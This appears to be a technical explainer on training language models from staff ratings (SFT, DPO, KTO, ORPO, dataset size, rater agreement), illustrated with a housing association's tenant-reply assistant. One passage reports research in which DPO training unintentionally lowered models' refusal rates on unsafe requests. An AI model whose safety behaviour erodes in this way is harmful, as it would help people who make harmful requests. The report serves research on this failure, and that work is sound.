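The association could easily make the same mistake. Staff may approve nearly every draft that says "We need to inspect the problem before we can give you a date", because it commits them to nothing, and reject many drafts that give a date. If replies without a date make up most of the training set, the model will learn to avoid giving tenants dates. Filtering also favours easy cases. In one of Chaudhry's training sets, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they accounted for only 7% of the correct answers. Before training, someone should count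 each type of reply, compare the shares with those in a normal month's messages, and add or remove examples where they differ badly.

OpenAI also advises developers to give every example the same format that the model will receive in use. For the association, that means laying out the tenant's message and the retrieved passages in the same way, and including the same page of instructions. Leaving out the instructions makes training cheaper, but the model then has to learn the rules from the examples alone and may need more of them. OpenAI recommends keeping the instructions, especially when there are fewer than 100 examples.

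Each example must also contain the information that its reply depends on. Suppose a member of staff looks up the engineer's diary and adds "Our engineer will visit at 10am on Thursday" to a draft. If the diary entry isn't in the prompt, the model can only learn that good replies contain precise appointments, and it will start to invent them. The software should put the diary entry in the prompt, in training and in use, or someone should remove the sentence from the example.

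Some examples are conversations in which only the last of several replies is good. The assistant might offer £50, a member of staff might object, and the assistant might then write a proper letter. OpenAI's format lets a developer give any reply a weight of 0, which removes its tokens from the loss, just as the tenant's message is left out. The £50 reply stays in the prompt so the letter still makes sense, but the model isn't trained either to write that reply or to avoid it.

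### What imitation leaves out

In the boiler reply, "emergency" would put the repair in the wrong category, but SFT lowered its probability only because the probabilities of all the tokens must add up to 1. The size of the drop depended on how likely the word was. The loss doesn't distinguish a breach of policy from a different choice of words, so a harmless alternative with the same probability, such as "important", would have dropped just as much.

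Training on good responses can make a bad response more likely if it resembles them. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* by training a small model on only the preferred response from each pair in a set of human comparisons. The rejected responses also became more probable, sometimes more so than the preferred ones. Ren and Sutherland saw a milder effect in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, where the probability of the rejected responses rose slightly, then fell as training continued. An organisation that stops after one or two epochs might stop before much of that fall.

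Ren and Sutherland also found that the model became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. They suggest that this causes some false statements after tuning. The association's model could, for example, give a tenant with a broken gutter the three-day deadline for hot water.

The £50 draft shows how the increase can happen. Suppose that 30% of the model's drafts open with a warm apology and 20% of those offer money, so 6% of all drafts make an unauthorised offer. The good replies nearly all open with an apology and never offer money. After training, 90% of drafts open with an apology and 10% of those offer money. Unauthorised offers have therefore risen to 9% of all drafts, even though every reply in the training set was good. More good replies might eventually bring the figure down, but training directly against the offer requires a method that uses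 the £50 draft itself, marked as bad.

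## How can a model learn from responses marked bad?

The obvious way to train against the £50 draft is to reverse SFT by lowering the probability of each token in the bad reply. This makes the bad reply rarer, but used alone it also tends to ruin the model. Later methods mostly try to keep the benefit while limiting the damage.

### Why a plain penalty is unstable

Reverse SFT minimises ln P(bad reply), which has no lowest value. Cutting the probability from one in ten to one in a hundred lowers ln P by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in ten million to one in a hundred million. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped writing anything like the bad reply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* that this objective also doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

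The penalty also falls on harmless words in the £50 draft, such as "we will" and "your", which the association's good letters need too.

When training lowers the probability of a bad reply, most of that probability moves to whichever alternatives were already most likely. Suppose staff reject a draft in which the model followed "As a gesture of goodwill, we will" with "credit". Training against "credit" lowers its score and raises the score of every other word in proportion to its own probability. The table shows the effect of one large step, with invented starting figures.

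| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| credit (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| refund | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| arrange | 0.30 | 0.26 |

"Refund" became more likely, even though it is as much an unauthorised offer as "credit". "Arrange", the only harmless word of the three, became less likely although nobody had rejected it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to raise the probability of preferred summaries and lower that of rejected ones, with no limit on the penalty. For a Reddit post about a relationship, the model produced the word "girl" followed by "when" dozens of times. Including good examples in the training did not prevent this failure.

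### Two early solutions

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, put a lower limit of 0 on the penalty. Their loss for each unwanted token is −ln(1 − P(token)), which falls from 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.11 at a probability of 0.1, and reaches 0 when the probability is 0.

They combined this with ordinary training on good text to stop models repeating themselves. In their baseline model's output, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Software can find repeated phrases automatically, but staff would have to highlight the offending words in the £50 draft.

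Conditional training keeps bad text in the training data and labels it as bad. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic scorer to put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line of the training text. The model learned to predict all of the text, and when it was used, the software put the "good" tag in the prompt. The average offensiveness score of the model's output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Across the paper's three tasks, conditional training gave the most consistently good balance between avoiding bad text and keeping the model capable, ahead of unlikelihood training and filtering out bad text.

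But these models had 124 million weights and were trained from scratch. When Korbak and colleagues added the tags only in later fine-tuning, the amount of offensive text fell much less. An organisation tuning someone else's model can add the tags only in fine-tuning.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on pairs. Each pair has one prompt, a good response and a bad response. For the boiler message, the good response is the letter with the Friday deadline and the bad one is the £50 draft. The software also keeps a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and measures how far each response has moved from it:

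change(response) = ln P(response | prompt) − ln P_ref(response | prompt)

loss = −ln σ(β × [change(good) − change(bad)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how close the model stays to the reference model, and 0.1 is a common choice.

The formula comes from the older method of tuning a model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this problem, which gives the ideal model for any set of scores:

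P(response) = P_ref(response) × e^(score/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving the equation for the score gives β × change + β × ln Z. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(score A − score B). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z is the same for both and cancels out. This leaves the DPO loss, with no reward model to train. Because Z cancels only when the prompts match, DPO needs two responses to the same message and can't pair a thumbs-up for one tenant's letter with a thumbs-down for another's.

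The table gives the loss in four cases with β at 0.1. Changes in log-probability are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. A 2-nat increase makes a response 7.4 times as probable, and a 1-nat decrease leaves it with just over a third of its former probability.

| Case | Good response | Bad response | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Good up, bad down | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
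| Both down | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both up | +6 | +1 | 5 | 0.474 |

The loss depends only on the gap, so the second, third and fourth rows all have the same loss. Most people would call the second row a success, but in the third the model has become less likely to write the good letter, and in the fourth it has become more likely to write the bad one.

DPO fixes much of what was wrong with the plain penalty. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−β × gap), which, with β = 0.1, is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at a gap of 5 and 0.05 at a gap of 30. The updates therefore shrink for pairs that the model already separates well. A larger β makes them shrink at a smaller gap. With β = 0.5, the loss is already down to 0.079 at a gap of 5.

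Words that both letters share also cause less trouble. If both open with "I'm sorry you have no hot water", the terms for those words are identical and cancel. The cancellation is exact only up to the first word that differs, because the probability of each later word depends on the words before it.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. GPT-4 picked the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model tuned with a reward model. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose the DPO model's 58% of the time.

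### When the good response becomes less likely

In practice, the good and the bad response often both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as the same letter with slightly different wording, but dangerous if it goes to worse ones.

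Even very simple training can make the preferred answer less likely and its opposite more likely. Researchers trained small models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt in each training run. When OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

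A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that partly encodes the token's meaning. DPO raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Both words are negative, so the subtraction removes much of what they share. The remaining direction can have little to do with "No" and can favour "Yes".

Razin and colleagues then tried to use DPO to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal. For over 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, and a scoring model picked the better one. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

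The association could make the same kind of pair by accident. Suppose staff compare two drafts that both correctly don't mention money, and choose the warmer one. Training makes the other draft less likely, and some of the probability it loses could go to drafts that offer £50. Nobody has tested this on tenants' letters, but a pair in which one draft breaks the rule and the other follows it is clearly safer.

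The common practice of first training the model on the good responses through SFT may add to the problem. The reference model then already gives them a high probability, and most further changes will lower it on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a similar argument, which concludes that the fall is inevitable. That seems too strong, because in Razin and colleagues' experiments the good responses became more likely when the pairs were sufficiently distinct.

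Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Removing pairs that are too alike.** Razin and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Training on only the 5% least similar pairs prevented the fall in refusals and raised them.
- **Adding an SFT term.** The loss then also rises whenever the good response becomes less likely. This prevented the fall in refusals too, but raised them less than filtering did.
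- **Easing off on responses that are already rare.** *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push on a bad response once its probability is very low, because pushing further teaches little and does most of the damage.
- **Choosing bad responses the model might really write.** *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, traces the squeezing effect to "easy" bad examples, which the model already separates from good ones.

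Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating two responses did not predict displacement, so a staff correction isn't a bad training pair just because it keeps most of the draft. In the riskiest pairs, the bad response was often longer than the good one, so corrections that mostly delete text may be worth checking more closely.

The DPO loss can't show whether the good replies are becoming less probable, whichever remedy is used. Someone should also record their probability during training, and read some new drafts if it falls.

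### Learning from single ratings

Most of the association's ratings are a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one draft, with no second draft to compare it with. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) can use these ratings as they are. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. In their experiments with money, a typical person weighed a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain.

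KTO uses the same measure of change as DPO, and compares it with a reference point z:

value of a good response = λ_good × σ(β × [change − z])

value of a bad response = λ_bad × σ(β × [z − change])

The loss for each response is its weight, λ, minus its value. With both weights at 1, each loss starts at 0.5. When β is 0.1 and z is 1, the loss is 0.475 for a good response whose log-probability has risen by 2 nats, and 0.401 for a bad one whose log-probability has fallen by 3 nats.

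The reference point, z, measures how far the model has moved in general. Computing it exactly would be slow, so the software estimates it by putting replies after the wrong prompts. For example, it might put the letter about the boiler after a message about a gutter and check whether the letter has become more probable there too. If it has, z rises and the boiler letter's own increase counts for less. With z at 2, the good response in the example would still have a loss of 0.5. The software treats z as a fixed number in each update, so z affects how much each example changes the weights but not the direction of the change.

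KTO pushes hardest on responses near the reference point, and the push fades on both sides of it, so a response that is very hard for the model to learn has little effect on training. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. KTO's approach helps if the difficult example was rated wrongly, but hurts if it reflects a rare but important rule.

Disagreement between raters also affects DPO and KTO differently. Suppose 60% of staff prefer letter A to letter B, and 40% prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that DPO can still leave the model more likely to write B if the reference model favoured B strongly enough. With β at 0.1, B would need to start out about 58 times as likely as A. KTO with equal weights moves the model towards A. A 58-fold difference, or about 4 nats, is plausible for whole letters, whose probabilities can differ by many nats.

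### Setting the two weights

Suppose the association has 900 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down. With equal weights, the good drafts would have nine times as much influence in total. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_good × number of good responses) / (λ_bad × number of bad responses)

is between 1 and 1.5. If λ_good is 1, a λ_bad of 9 gives a ratio of 900/900 = 1, and a λ_bad of 6 gives 900/600 = 1.5. The association would therefore choose a weight between 6 and 9 for bad drafts.

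They found this range by experiment and don't treat it as a fixed rule. Where avoiding harm matters more than producing the best possible text, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones. The association might reasonably do that for unauthorised payments, with a λ_bad of 12. A high weight also magnifies labelling mistakes, because each wrong thumbs-down then counts 12 times as much as a thumbs-up. With only 100 bad drafts, someone could check them all in a day or so.

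### How KTO compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the two methods on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion weights. They trained the models on three public collections of human preferences: Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP. For KTO, they split each pair of responses into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 then judged whether each model's answers were better than those SFT would have used as targets.

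After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so on those with 7 and 30 billion weights, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the four Pythia models. DPO without SFT also made the models ramble, sometimes inventing both sides of a long conversation, while KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. In an earlier comparison of other methods, including DPO, preference training added almost nothing to SFT for models with up to 7 billion weights.

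Two experiments tested whether KTO needs matched pairs of good and bad responses. In the first, up to 90% of the good examples were removed, all the bad ones were kept, and λ_good was raised to compensate. A Llama model with 7 billion weights trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. The second experiment kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, which cut the data by 72%. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on this smaller set beat the targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO and 60.0% for DPO when each used all the data.

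Human judges saw a larger difference between the two methods than GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred the KTO model's answers to the targets 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time.

The association will probably be short of bad ratings, however, rather than good ones. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, tested both shortages at LinkedIn. They used a version of KTO on a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. Good examples helped more than bad ones. This is mildly encouraging for a team whose ratings are mostly thumbs up, though the result comes from one unusual model.

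Ethayarajh and colleagues caution that no loss is best for every purpose. They recommend KTO for responses rated individually, especially when one rating is much more common than the other, and expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions. None of their tests used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that people had given during ordinary work.

### ORPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), from Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and preference training in one stage. Airbnb used it with feedback from its support agents. The loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the good response plus a small penalty based on the odds of the two responses. The odds of a response are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P is 0.6 for the good response and 0.4 for the bad one, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and their ratio is 2.25. The penalty is −ln σ(ln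 2.25) = 0.37. With a typical weight of 0.1, this adds 0.04 to an SFT loss of 0.51.

ORPO trains mainly by SFT on the good response, which works against displacement, where the good response becomes less likely during training. It needs pairs of good and bad responses but no reference model, so it saves memory. The saving matters less with LoRA, because the original model with the LoRA add-on switched off can serve as the reference.

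In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests on a model with 7 billion weights, KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%. On a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6%, ORPO 47.5% and DPO 44.1%. The model had already been through SFT, so the tests did not measure the benefit of ORPO combining SFT and preference tuning in one step.

### How much bad examples teach

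DPO mixes the effects of good and bad examples in one set of weights, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated them. They trained two LoRA add-ons for the same model, one on correct answers to questions and the other on wrong answers. Both used ordinary SFT, so the second add-on learned to give wrong answers. To choose among the options for a new question, the software scored each one as

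ln P(answer | trained on correct answers) − ln P(answer | trained on wrong answers)

An answer scored well if the first version gave it a high probability and the second did not. The main experiment used 6,615 school science questions for training and 1,172 for testing. Mistral-7B answered 60.0% correctly before training, 66.3% after SFT on correct answers, and 81.2% with both add-ons.

Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 wrong answers, when eight extra updates added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one point. A hundred wrong answers can't contain much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and the wrong answers helped the model use it. Skipping the training on correct answers made little difference.

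Training on plausible wrong answers gave the best results. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", one training set used a plausible wrong option from the same question ("salt water"), another used an answer to a different science question, and a third used text from an unrelated test ("is playing the piano"). Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers alone had barely reduced the probability of plausible errors, and the £50 draft is an error of that kind.

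These results don't carry over directly to writing letters, because the two add-ons choose among existing answers and, as Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge, can't easily generate text. Accuracy on the second test, HellaSwag, rose from 83.2% to 96.3%, but part of that gain may have come from the second add-on learning to spot the style of the language model that wrote the wrong options. The association could still use the idea as a check, training one add-on on approved drafts and another on rejected ones to flag new drafts that resemble the rejects.

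Wang and colleagues studied how good and bad responses each contribute to DPO training. They took the answers that a model gave at the end of training, then went back to earlier points and measured whether the good or the bad half of each update made those answers more likely. On prompts like those in the training data, most of the increase came from the good responses. On a different set of prompts, the good responses contributed more at first, but the bad responses contributed more later. Bad examples may therefore help mainly with situations that the training data didn't cover. The experiment used two small models, with 1.7 and 2.8 billion weights.

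### Recent comparisons

Researchers keep proposing new losses, usually with results that favour their own. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines an SFT term on the good response with a limit on how improbable each token of the bad response can become. The paper reports better results than DPO and SimPO, which uses no reference model, on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights.

The comparison may be unfair to the older methods. All three used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0000005, which Ethayarajh and colleagues give as the default for DPO on a model with 8 billion weights. That may be too low for LoRA, which usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that KTO's best rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's. An organisation would probably gain more from trying three or four learning rates with an established method than from adopting the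 latest loss.

### Matching the method to the feedback

The form of the feedback narrows the choice considerably.

| What staff have recorded | Suitable method | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Approved drafts only | SFT | Common faults can become more likely |
| Thumbs up and down on separate drafts | KTO | Weights for the rarer mark; mistaken ratings |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | KTO, with a pass mark and more weight on extreme scores | Staff who score more harshly than others |
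| Comparisons of two drafts for one message | SFT on the better drafts, then DPO | Pairs with no important difference; a fall in the probability of good replies |
| Corrections | SFT on the corrected letter, then DPO with the original as the bad response; or ORPO in one stage | Faults left in the correction; corrections that mostly delete text |
| Highlighted words or sentences | Unlikelihood training on the highlighted part | Other wordings of the same fault |
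| Rejected drafts only | None of these methods alone; staff should first correct some drafts | Damage to the model's general writing |

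## How many rated responses does it take?

The number varies widely. In published experiments, some models matched a human worker after training on fewer than 100 examples, and others were still improving after 5,000. An organisation that mainly wants a consistent tone can probably get it from about a hundred good replies. Sound judgement across many kinds of request is likely to take several hundred or a few thousand.

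The number depends partly on how much the house standard differs from what the model already does. The association's model can already write a warm, clear letter, so the examples only have to teach it the deadlines, the rule about money and a few habits. More varied requests take more ratings, because each kind needs its own examples. If 1% of tenants write about broken lifts, 500 randomly chosen ratings will include about five on lifts. Tone takes fewer examples than judgement, since every good reply shows the tone but only a few show how to tell an urgent leak from a routine one. Mistaken ratings also raise the number, because each one cancels part of what the correct ones teach.

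In most experiments on this question, the figures are numbers of complete answers that someone had written or checked, so the association should compare them with its number of approved and corrected letters, not its total number of clicks. Thumbs-down ratings can make up for some missing good examples, as they did in the KTO experiments when up to 90% of the good examples were removed.

### Small sets that changed a model's manner

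*Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to make GPT-3 respond in particular ways on eight sensitive subjects, such as opposing violence and not diagnosing illnesses. OpenAI's researchers wrote 80 questions with ideal answers, each 40 to 340 words long, and used them to fine-tune versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They also tuned control models on a set of similar size and style that didn't teach the chosen values.

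The researchers then asked each model 40 questions, sampled three answers to each, and had three people score every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. The models tuned on the 80 examples scored highest, and the effect was greater in larger models. The researchers had also used test results to revise the examples, so the figure of 80 leaves out the work of testing and revision.

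Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) tried to turn a model that had only been pretrained into a general assistant with 1,000 examples. They took 750 from internet forums and how-to articles, choosing for quality and variety, and wrote or selected another 250 by hand. The answers shared one style, but the questions ranged widely. People compared the resulting model, which had 65 billion weights, with other assistants on 300 new prompts and judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. It also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 automatically produced examples.

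Further tests on a smaller model suggested why so few examples were enough. With 2,000 examples in each set, the model scored higher when trained on varied questions than on uniform ones, and filtering the answers for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without more variety improved the scores very little.

The small set worked less well for a rule that few examples covered. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model declining a harmful request. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. The association could see something similar with its rule on money. A dozen examples might cover tenants who ask outright for compensation, but not a tenant who hints at it by writing that the last landlord "always made it right".

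Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. Later work supports this in part. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model. Untuned models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems, and an adaptation of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of text) brought one of them to 72.2%. However, the best scores on a test of following instructions required adaptations of over a megabyte.

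Other studies have found that style explains less of the effect of tuning. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that shallow changes were enough to make a model's output safer and less offensive, but left a gap on tasks that need knowledge. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the change is in a narrow set of stylistic words, but that changes to reasoning may go deeper. The 2021 and 2023 figures are therefore a fair guide for the association when teaching a tone, but a poor one when teaching repair categories.

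### What expert examples have achieved since 2025

In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tuned two small models on four kinds of medical work. They applied SFT first, then DPO with the same good answers, each paired with a bad one. The table gives the results for Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights. F1 falls with both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

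| Task | Training examples | Untuned | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting urinary infections by a fixed rule (F1) | 300 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Deciding whether a doctor or an assistant should answer a patient (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Deciding whether a patient's message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Answering medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
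| Summarising hospital notes (score out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |

Three hundred examples were enough for near-perfect results on a task with a fixed rule. Sorting patients' messages called for judgement, and SFT barely improved it even with more than four times as many examples. Adding bad answers then helped considerably, though the second model, Mistral, got slightly worse at judging urgency. Savage and colleagues did not vary the number of examples within a task, so the table can't show whether 600 messages would have worked as well as 1,300. The results do suggest that an organisation whose SFT results have stalled should try pairing its existing examples with bad responses before collecting more good ones.

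Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, varied the number of reports used for tuning. Their models copied facts from clinical reports into fixed fields, such as which breast a sample came from and whether it contained cancer. They counted a report as correct only if every field matched one person's labels. A second trained person achieved this on 75.5% to 85.8% of reports, depending on the type of report. A Llama model equalled the second person's score after tuning on 100 reports for breast, 95 for kidney, 43 for prostate and 72 for bone marrow.

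The true minimum may be lower, because for three of the four types the successful set was a quarter of the available training data, the smallest share the team tried. But the counts leave out another 71 to 293 labelled reports of each type, which the team set aside for choosing prompts and settings. Copying facts into fields is also much narrower work than writing to tenants. GPT-4 averaged 86.1% across the four types without any tuning, so a stronger starting model can bring the number of training examples needed close to zero.

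In several other experiments, gains slowed at a few hundred examples. *SFT-TA* (2025) tuned models to find themes in text, using 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples. The largest gain came between 100 and 300. After that, more examples mainly made results steadier from one training run to the next.

*Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) tested models that search for sentences explaining the terms in a statute. On a measure of the quality of the top ten results, the larger model scored 77.3% with 500 labelled examples, 77.9% with 1,000 and 79.0% with the full set. The smaller model gained much more from extra examples, which fits OpenAI's 2021 finding that larger models learn more from a small set.

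More examples can even do harm. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested sets of 60 to 1,920 question-and-answer examples and reports that accuracy peaked at 240 and often fell significantly with more. The task was recalling facts, and some of the training sets consisted of facts the model barely knew. That is another reason to leave deadlines and policies to retrieval.

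Models need more examples for unfamiliar work. In *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026), models had to rewrite formal rules for how programs exchange messages. Before tuning, only 9.7% of one model's attempts were valid. Training on 602 examples helped a lot but left much room for improvement, while going from 9,500 to 10,800 added almost nothing. The researchers tried no sizes between 602 and 9,500, so the gains could have levelled off well before 9,500.

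### When the target itself is noisy

The number of rated responses needed depends on the kind of judgement. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning models to predict how people respond to individual words. When the model predicted the age at which people thought they had learned a word, gains were small after about 2,000 words. It needed about 5,000 to predict how long people took to recognise a word, which varies much more from one occasion to the next.

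The benefit of tuning also depended on how closely the untuned model already agreed with people. Tuning on 2,000 age estimates for Spanish words raised the model's agreement with people to the level at which people agreed with each other. The same number of estimates for English words brought little improvement because the untuned model was already close to that level. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model may have started closer in English because its training was mostly in English, or because its training text included the English ratings.

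These models predicted a number for a word, which is far simpler than writing a letter. For the association, a noisy target would be a thumbs-up that depends on how busy the rater was.

### The doubling rule

An organisation can use its own examples to estimate how much additional data would improve its model. In its fine-tuning advice, OpenAI expects a similar improvement each time the number of training examples doubles. The organisation can estimate the size of that improvement by training one model on all its examples and another on half of them, then comparing the two.

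Suppose staff find 80% of drafts acceptable from a model trained on 200 letters, and 84% from one trained on 400. The rule predicts another gain of four percentage points, to 88%, with 800 letters. That gain would take 400 more letters, twice as many as the previous one.

The rule can't hold for ever, because it would eventually predict that more than 100% of drafts are acceptable. The table compares it with two other curves that fit the same two results. In the first, each doubling removes a fifth of the remaining failures, as the doubling from 200 to 400 examples did. In the second, 8% of drafts stay unacceptable however many examples there are, and each doubling removes a third of the other failures.

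| Training letters | Four points per doubling | A fifth of failures removed | 8% of failures can't be removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 400 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 800 | 88% | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| 1,600 | 92% | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| 3,200 | 96% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 6,400 | 100% | 93.4% | 90.4% |

All three curves are nearly identical at the next doubling but differ by almost ten points by 6,400 letters. The test is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding whether to double the set once, but a bad one for planning a year of rating. It also needs a large enough test set, since a four-point gap on 100 letters could easily be chance.

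In practice, learning curves flatten for several reasons. Later examples increasingly repeat information from earlier ones. Training can't fix some causes of failure, such as a search that returns the wrong policy. Disagreement among the people who supply the examples also limits performance. For example, OpenAI says that if people agree on only 70% of the passages to extract from a text, a model probably won't do better than that.

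The gain per doubling varies between tasks. O'Neill and colleagues tripled the training set from 5,000 to 15,000 examples on two of the Baseten customers' datasets. The loss fell by about 20% on the leasing task and 8% on the security task, or roughly 13% and 5% per doubling. The percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, so one organisation's curve is a poor guide to another's. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better letters.

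Training on new examples works better than repeating the same ones. O'Neill and colleagues compared training repeatedly on 5,000 examples with training on 10,000 different ones, keeping the total number of examples processed, including repeats, the same. The larger set gave a lower loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

### How often experts agree

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It varies widely even among trained raters, depending mostly on how clearly the right answer is defined.

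The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, a test of medical answers from AI models. Physicians judged whether answers met specific criteria, such as telling the patient to seek emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had exactly two raters. HealthBench's own measure, which gives equal weight to criteria met and not met, puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, depending on the subject.

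Those figures should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two people who ticked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. The association should make the same comparison. If staff approve 90% of drafts, two raters who approved at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time.

| What people judged | Agreement |
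|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions, with an answer key (Savage and colleagues) | 97.2% |
| Single facts in clinical reports (Liu, Lian and colleagues) | 92.4% to 97.3% |
| Every required fact in a clinical report (the same study) | 75.5% to 85.8% |
| Which of two general answers is better (Zhou and colleagues) | 78% to 82%, with half credit if only one person called it a tie |
| Whether a medical answer meets a criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 77.5% |

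The second and third rows come from the same reports and people. Small disagreements over single facts add up when a report has to be right in every field. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a whole letter has the same problem, because it combines the deadline, the money rule, the tone and the next step into one rating. Staff who rate these separately will probably agree more often on each.

Raters also tend to disagree more about borderline answers. In the HealthBench data, physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the ones in between, although some of that pattern comes simply from averaging yes-or-no votes. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compared two groups of physicians grading the same Chinese medical answers, found many disputes over answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency help. A letter telling a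 tenant "we'll be in touch soon" is likely to divide the repairs team in the same way.

### What random mistakes cost

If 100 drafts all deserve a thumbs-up and staff make no mistakes, thumbs up outnumber thumbs down by 100. If staff press the wrong button on a random 20%, the count is 80 to 20, and the lead falls to 60. In general, flipping a random share e of the labels shrinks the signal (here, the lead) to (1 − 2e) of its true size.

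More ratings can make up for this, but slowly. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of ratings, so a signal 0.6 times as strong needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8 times, as many:

ratings needed = ratings needed without mistakes × 1/(1 − 2e)²

The association can estimate the multiplier by having two people rate the same sample of drafts separately. If each makes random mistakes at rate e, they agree on a share A = 1 − 2e(1 − e) of drafts, and the multiplier is 1/(2A − 1).

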